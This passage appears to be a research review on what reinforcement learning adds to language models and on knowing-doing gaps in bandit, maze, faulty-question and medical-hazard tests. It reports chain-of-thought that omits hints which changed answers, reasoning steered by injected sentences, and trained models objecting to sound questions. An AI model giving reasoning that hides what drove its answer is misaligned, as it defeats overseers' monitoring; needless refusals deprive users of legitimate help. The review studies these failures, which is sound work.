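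*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ProRL models with their starting model question by question, with at least a thousand attempts per question for each model. Several of its authors also helped develop ProRL. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never did, but it failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Chance would explain some of these differences, but chance alone wouldn't produce nearly four times as many losses as gains.

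The gains can still be large in practice, because nobody can use a model that needs thousands of attempts. In one puzzle, the model has to colour 20 points so that no two connected points have the same colour. An earlier ProRL model solved 88% of these puzzles on a single attempt, while the starting model solved practically none with four attempts and 90% with 4,096. On a set of questions about dice, the starting model solved none with four attempts and all of them with 8,192.

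On a leg-counting task, by contrast, training raised the success rate with one attempt per problem from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 40% of the problems and the trained model solved 30%.

Such losses seem avoidable in RL. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k could never fall if training only multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. The losses must therefore have another cause, perhaps that training on one problem changes the answers to others. The hybrid that took 4% of its tokens from an RL model kept most of that model's accuracy and solved more of the AIME problems within 256 attempts (67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the RL model).

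ProRL's starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so these results show what RL adds to a reasoning model, not a base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a modest benefit from longer training. Much of the early improvement was only in answer format, but a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the claim that RL only teaches a model when to reason. Most of what RL achieves builds on solutions the base model could already find, but long training can make a model reliably produce solutions that were previously very rare.

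### Why the tendency would be uneven

Training that works by checking answers will improve some skills more than others. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument about why people disagree over how good the models are. Some have tried ChatGPT's free voice mode and seen it fail silly questions, while others have watched OpenAI's paid programming assistant, Codex, reorganise a large program in an hour. In an earlier essay, Karpathy argued that reinforcement learning works efficiently only where software can check the result. Software can check programs and answers to maths problems, but not most writing or advice.

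The CORE-100 results are better evidence than Karpathy's example that a single model can be uneven. GPT-5.4 missed hidden constraints in CORE-100 only when something had to be present at the destination. Karpathy's example involves voice mode and Codex, which run on different models.

Training on maths may not improve reasoning on other kinds of questions. Wen and colleagues suggest that their RL model didn't improve on Minerva because it had trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers. The survey notes that reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers helps much less with general questions. A model trained this way might learn to reason carefully about anything that looks like a competition problem but answer a casual question about an errand immediately.

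The car wash question does have a checkable answer, so developers could include questions like it in training. But RL can only learn from differences between attempts. In the common method that Wen and colleagues analyse, the score for an attempt is:

score = (reward for the attempt − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt at a question fails, each attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 trials without special instructions. If its true success rate were 1%, a group of eight attempts would contain a success only about 8% of the time. Developers can get around this by starting training with easier versions of the question, or with a prompt that makes the model state the task first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity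 in LLMs* (2026) claims that a well-chosen curriculum can even extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model.

Rewarding the right answer could also teach a model a shortcut instead of reasoning. If the car has to be at the destination in every training question, a model that always recommends driving scores as well as one that reasons correctly, so training does not favour reasoning. Matched pairs, in which the car is needed in one question but not in the other, would prevent this. They take a lot of work to produce because people have to check them, whereas a program can generate and mark arithmetic problems without limit.

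### Whether more training would close the gap

If training mainly teaches models when to use reasoning abilities they already have, training on a fairly small and varied set of everyday questions should improve their answers to many others. In Tsui's training experiment, examples from outside maths helped a model correct its own maths mistakes, which offers some support for this. On this view, models still make the car wash mistake because developers haven't rewarded them for looking for hidden requirements. Once developers do, models should also look for them in questions they weren't trained on.

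If models lack the abilities themselves, progress will be slower. RL gives no signal on questions a model never gets right, and distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, which the developers of the leading models may not have. Developers could still train a model on each type of mistake people discover, but people would keep finding new types.

Researchers could decide between these possibilities by training two copies of an open base model with RL. One copy would see only maths problems. The other would also see matched pairs of everyday questions covering four of the five types of hidden constraint, leaving out the type in which something has to be present at the destination. The researchers would then measure both copies' selectivity on pairs of the missing type. Pass@k would be useless for this, because a model that chose at random between two options would nearly always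 be right at least once in many attempts.

If the second copy did much better than the first on a type of constraint it had never practised, it would have learned a general habit of looking for requirements, using knowledge about cars and car washes that the base model already had. If it improved only on the four types it had practised, developers would have to keep teaching each type separately. The experiment would need to include large models, because steering closed much less of the gap on competition maths for the 7B and 32B models than for the smallest ones.

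## When a model works out the answer and does something else

Even a model that always knew when to reason could state or compute the right choice and then make another, which researchers call a knowing-doing gap. The model has already done the reasoning in these cases, so raising its effort or training it to reason more often might not help.

To show that a model worked out the answer and did something else, researchers need evidence of what it knew as well as what it did. Some read the model's written reasoning, some ask it a separate question, and others train a classifier on its internal activity. All of these methods can wrongly indicate that the model reached a conclusion.

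### A model that avoids untried buttons

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on bandit tasks, named after slot machines. The model sees several coloured buttons. Each gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know. The model presses one button on each of 50 turns and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It has to balance pressing the button that has given the highest rewards so far against trying others that might give more.

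A standard rule for this problem, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives every button a score and picks the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, which is large for buttons with few presses. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it presses any button twice.

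One of the published examples has 11 presses, four on blue and seven on green.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Any other button | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

Under the rule, the next press should go to one of the untried buttons.

In 64 games of 50 steps each, Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write down the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted the working as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. The working was correct 87% of the time (89% according to the appendix). After correct working, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already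 tried. If these figures are instead shares of all steps, as their sum suggests, the model pressed the right button about 24% of the time after correct working.

Once every button has been tried, the greedy choice is also the right one, and Schmied and colleagues count it as right. The 58% must therefore consist entirely of steps at which the model should have pressed a new button but pressed an old one. A model that never tries the last button can repeat this mistake at every remaining step, so the figure may reflect one repeated mistake more than many separate failures. The 87% is also less impressive than it sounds, because while any button remains untried, a model can identify the highest score just by noting that untried buttons have infinite scores, without getting any of the other sums right.

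In the published example, the model gave the untried buttons infinite scores and noted that it would explore them later. It then wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green," and pressed green. Pressing green was consistent with the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its scores. Whether the model "knew" the right answer depends on whether having the right scores is enough, or whether it also had to draw the right conclusion from them. One example can't show how many of the other cases were like this.

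### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on the rewards they earned. After training, both came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The 2-billion model tried 12% more of the buttons in games with ten. Before training, it had tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even when that action earned little reward. When the prompt contained few repetitions, training reduced this copying from 70% of choices to 35%. Adding a reward for each new button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

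Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in a 27B model without that training. The smaller models they trained did explore more, which is the behaviour the large model lacked. However, the results don't show that a trained model follows its own scores more often.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the problem was mainly a reluctance to explore. The untrained 27B model almost matched the UCB rule when software made it try every button once at the start, so it could evidently choose well between buttons once it had seen the result of each. Sticking with a familiar button can also be sensible when there is little time to benefit from exploring. In games with 20 buttons and 50 presses, the untrained 9B and 27B models lost less reward than the rule did. But in the test of knowing and doing, the model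 had explicit instructions to follow the rule.

Models could also learn to act well without writing anything down. When Schmied and colleagues trained some models to imitate the rule's choices, those models did about as well as the rule, whether or not the demonstrations included the calculations.

### The same test with a much lower score for knowing

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, trained small models to draft a plan before they search scientific papers for an answer. To test whether this also helps a model act on what it works out, they used the bandit test with three options instead of many. The table gives shares of all steps, except in the last column.

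| | Computed the right option | Computed it and chose it | Computed it and chose another | Share of correct working that it followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 41.6% |
| The same model after PaperGuide training | 16.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 50.3% |

Gemma 2 27B computed the right option in nearly nine steps out of ten, and Qwen2.5-7B in fewer than one in seven. Model size probably explains part of the difference. The number of options may matter too, because a model can try all three in its first three presses and must then get the sums right. Neither explains why Qwen2.5-7B did worse than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. Perhaps many of its responses contained no scores that the researchers' software could read.

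The score for doing means little here because both models rarely reached the right option, so the last column describes a small and unusual selection of steps. The trained model computed the right option but chose another in 8.2% of all steps, about as often as before training (8.0%), although Wang and colleagues see the rise from 41.6% to 50.3% as a narrower gap.

### Faults that models find only when asked

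Bandit tasks are unfamiliar and involve repeated calculation. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues looked instead for a gap between knowing and acting in ordinary question answering (*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, 2026). About 100 students contributed science questions with natural errors, such as a false premise or missing information. The collection, FaultyScience, has over 15,000 questions. The test set consists of 1,000 that two annotators both judged impossible to answer as written.

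Ahn and colleagues asked the models each question in three ways. They asked only for an answer, asked for an answer and reminded the model to state any problem that prevented one, or asked directly whether the question had such a problem. The table shows how often the models recognised the problem.

| | Asked to answer | With the reminder | Asked whether there was a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
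| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

In one question, a collection of decks has 543 club cards, and Jake takes 561 of them and returns 111. GPT-4 answered that 93 were left. When Ahn and colleagues asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 pointed out that Jake couldn't hold more clubs than there were. The researchers read 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 found the fault only when asked. In about 35% of them, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about another 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

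The last column of the table probably overstates what the models knew. A model that always objected would score 100%, as it would on SaliTrap's impossible plans, so we would also need the same models' answers about sound questions. The first column may also be too harsh. Someone who wrongly remarks that quenching and tempering are the same, then asks how enthalpy applies to metalworking, may well prefer getting an answer to being refused one.

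Still, the first and last columns are so far apart that some of the gap is very likely real. Even with the reminder that a question might be faulty, the models missed more than half of the faults.

Ahn and colleagues' remedy is to make the model choose between an answer and a diagnosis before it responds. They had Qwen2.5-72B write both for each of about 14,000 training questions, and they put a different marker at the start of each kind. They then trained the model on these responses, with more weight on the diagnoses. The trained model writes a marker first, then the matching kind of response. On FaultyScience, with no reminder, its score rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, while its score on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, stayed at about 34%.

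No stronger model supplied the diagnoses, so the improvement must have come largely from what Qwen2.5-72B could already do. This is good evidence of an unused ability, but the training questions all came from the faulty collection, so the model may partly have learned to object more readily. A second version, trained on GPT-4's responses, shows that this can happen. It gave a diagnosis for about 13% of 187 sound questions about cause and effect, though for none of the GPQA questions. Ahn and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the model trained on its own output, which objected to faulty questions considerably more often.

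The second version also had a small knowing-doing gap. On FaultyScience, 27.5% of its responses didn't match the marker it had just written. Usually the marker indicated that it would answer, but it diagnosed the fault instead, which improved the response.

### Walking into a wall

Researchers can test an agent more precisely when it moves around a map, because they know the best move at every step. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model received the whole map at every step and made 3,194 decisions.

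In the three most striking cases, the model tried to walk into a wall, even though it correctly reported in a separate query about the same map that this direction was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are. The separate query may also have led the model to look at a cell it hadn't considered when choosing its move, in which case it didn't know about the wall at the time. Okcu and colleagues make the same point about all of these reports.

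For broader evidence, they interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in 46 decisions, each time asking which move it currently preferred and six questions about the map. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer about the map changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct. Many of the bad changes therefore can't be explained by misreading the walls, the key or the door. The model may still have planned the route badly, which would be a failure of reasoning rather than a failure to act on a conclusion.

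Okcu and colleagues also define a belief-action gap that doesn't rely on questions. They estimate from the model's internal activity where it places itself on the map, and infer from its past moves how much it values each position. Then:

gap = expected value of the best available move − expected value of the move it made

Suppose a model's internal activity gives an 80% chance of one cell and 20% of another. Moving up is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and moving left is worth the reverse. Moving up therefore has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

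Across all the decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. This drop may mean that reasoning brings actions into line with beliefs, but much of the measured gap could come from errors in the estimated values rather than from the model's behavior. With four moves to choose from, those values predicted only 29% of moves made at once and 45% of those made after reasoning.

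### What a classifier can read from a model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a much larger gap in a medical setting. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous combination of drugs. Its responses flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%). The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate hazards from harmless cases, and it reached an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtract the first percentage from the second to get a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

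AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC is different from the share of hazards the classifier would catch, which depends on how high a score must be to raise the alarm. The 53 points therefore come from subtracting a share of hazards from a measure of ranking.

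We can put the model's responses on the same scale. If a system can only flag a case or not, its AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it flags and the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. The model left 84.4% of the harmless cases unflagged, so its AUROC is about 65%, and the gap shrinks to 33 points.

The gap shrinks further when the responses are counted correctly. Basu and colleagues searched them for keywords, which missed advice in the third person, such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. A better search found that the model had flagged 72.9% of the hazards, or about 105, including roughly half of the 79 originally counted as missed.

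The classifier could also have scored well without knowing any medicine, just by recognising differences in writing style. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients' records. The table puts these possibilities on one scale. The second, third and fourth figures are calculated from the published counts, and the third relies on the assumption that the better search didn't find more false alarms.

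| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| The model's responses, by keyword | 65% |
| The model's responses, by the better search | 79% |
| Judging only by who wrote the case | 83% |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity | 98% |

The classifier beats the style-only guess by a wide margin, but style may account for part of its success. It scored at least 95% at every one of the model's 28 layers, including the earliest, where the model has done little processing. This suggests that word choice was enough to separate most cases. Testing the classifier on the physicians' cases alone would remove the difference in source.

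Even an AUROC of 98% from a fair test wouldn't show that the model itself had identified the hazardous cases, because the classifier learned from physicians' labels, which the model didn't have. A trained classifier may be able to use information in a model's internal activity that plays no part in what the model writes.

An experiment by Okcu and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution. A simple model trained on the internal activity of an agent in a four-room maze predicted the best move 96% of the time, but the agent's actual move only 45% of the time. The agent may have known the best move and often ignored it, or best moves may follow a neater pattern that is easier to learn.

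Changing the internal activity is a better test, because if the model uses the information, changing it should change the response. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. One pushed the activity towards its usual state when the model catches a hazard. At high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct responses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and spoiled 5, no better than a push in a random direction. Another method found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but adjusting the top 20 changed no responses. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has knowledge that current methods can't turn into action. The results are equally consistent with the model never having used most of the information the classifier read.

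### When the written reasoning is not the source of the answer

All the comparisons of a model's working with its actions assume that the working shows how the model reached its choice. Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only about 25% of its chains of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The remaining chains of thought gave other reasons for the answer.

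Okcu and colleagues studied when a model makes its choice. They cut off GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move immediately. In the typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through, with more than 500 tokens still to come. In 753 decisions, the reasoning contained a sentence that settled on a move, and in all but one of these the model's preference had become stable before that sentence. Okcu and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that also found reasoning models can settle on an answer well before they finish writing.

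The reasoning still affects the model's choice. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the average probability of the move it finally made rose from 35% near the start of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. Okcu and colleagues also took the map from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move, as if the model had just written it. The model followed the added reasoning more than the map, giving the move it had made after that reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that map only 13% to 17%.

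When the researchers added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if its confidence in the move it had originally settled on was below 70%. With confidence of 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. Adjusting the model's internal activity to push it towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push.

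These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A model's written reasoning can strongly influence its answer and still leave out a hint that also influenced it. A model can also choose a move because of the first half of its reasoning, then write a second half that doesn't affect that choice.

Reasoning that starts after a model already favours an answer could also produce what looks like a knowing-doing gap. Gemma 2 27B might have favoured the green button before it began its calculations, then computed the right scores and pressed green regardless. Researchers could test this in the bandit task with the same interruptions, by asking the model to press a button before it has computed any scores.

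### Telling an unused conclusion from a missing one

In the bandit task, the first step would be to read both the scores and the stated conclusion in each response. Some wrong presses will follow from wrong scores, and others from right scores but a wrong conclusion, as in the published example. Only a press that contradicts the stated conclusion is a clear failure to act on it. A quick test is to have software press whichever button the model names as best. If that earns much more reward than the model's own presses, the model was losing reward by not acting on its conclusions.

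Researchers could then replace the conclusion by changing "green" to the name of an untried button in the model's own text, and let the model continue. If it pressed the new button, it was able to act on such a conclusion, and the original mistake must have come earlier. GPT-OSS-20B's response to added sentences suggests that models usually follow a conclusion once it is in the text. If so, models may fairly rarely write the right choice and then make another, and many reported gaps may be failures to draw the conclusion.

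When the evidence that a model knows something comes from a separate question, we can test whether it uses that knowledge by adding its answer to the original prompt. For example, we could show GPT-OSS-20B its own report that the cell to the left is a wall before it chooses a move. If it stopped walking into the wall, that would suggest it could use the fact but hadn't recalled it when needed. If it still walked into the wall, it would be failing to use a fact stated in the prompt. The hidden constraints in CORE-100 mostly seem to be failures of recall, since even the weakest model nearly always chose correctly once the prompt stated the constraint. The same test on FaultyScience should include sound questions, and should show the model its own verdict whether or not it was right. A model that objected whenever it had reported a problem would be acting consistently, but we would still need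 the sound questions to know whether its verdicts were reliable enough to act on.
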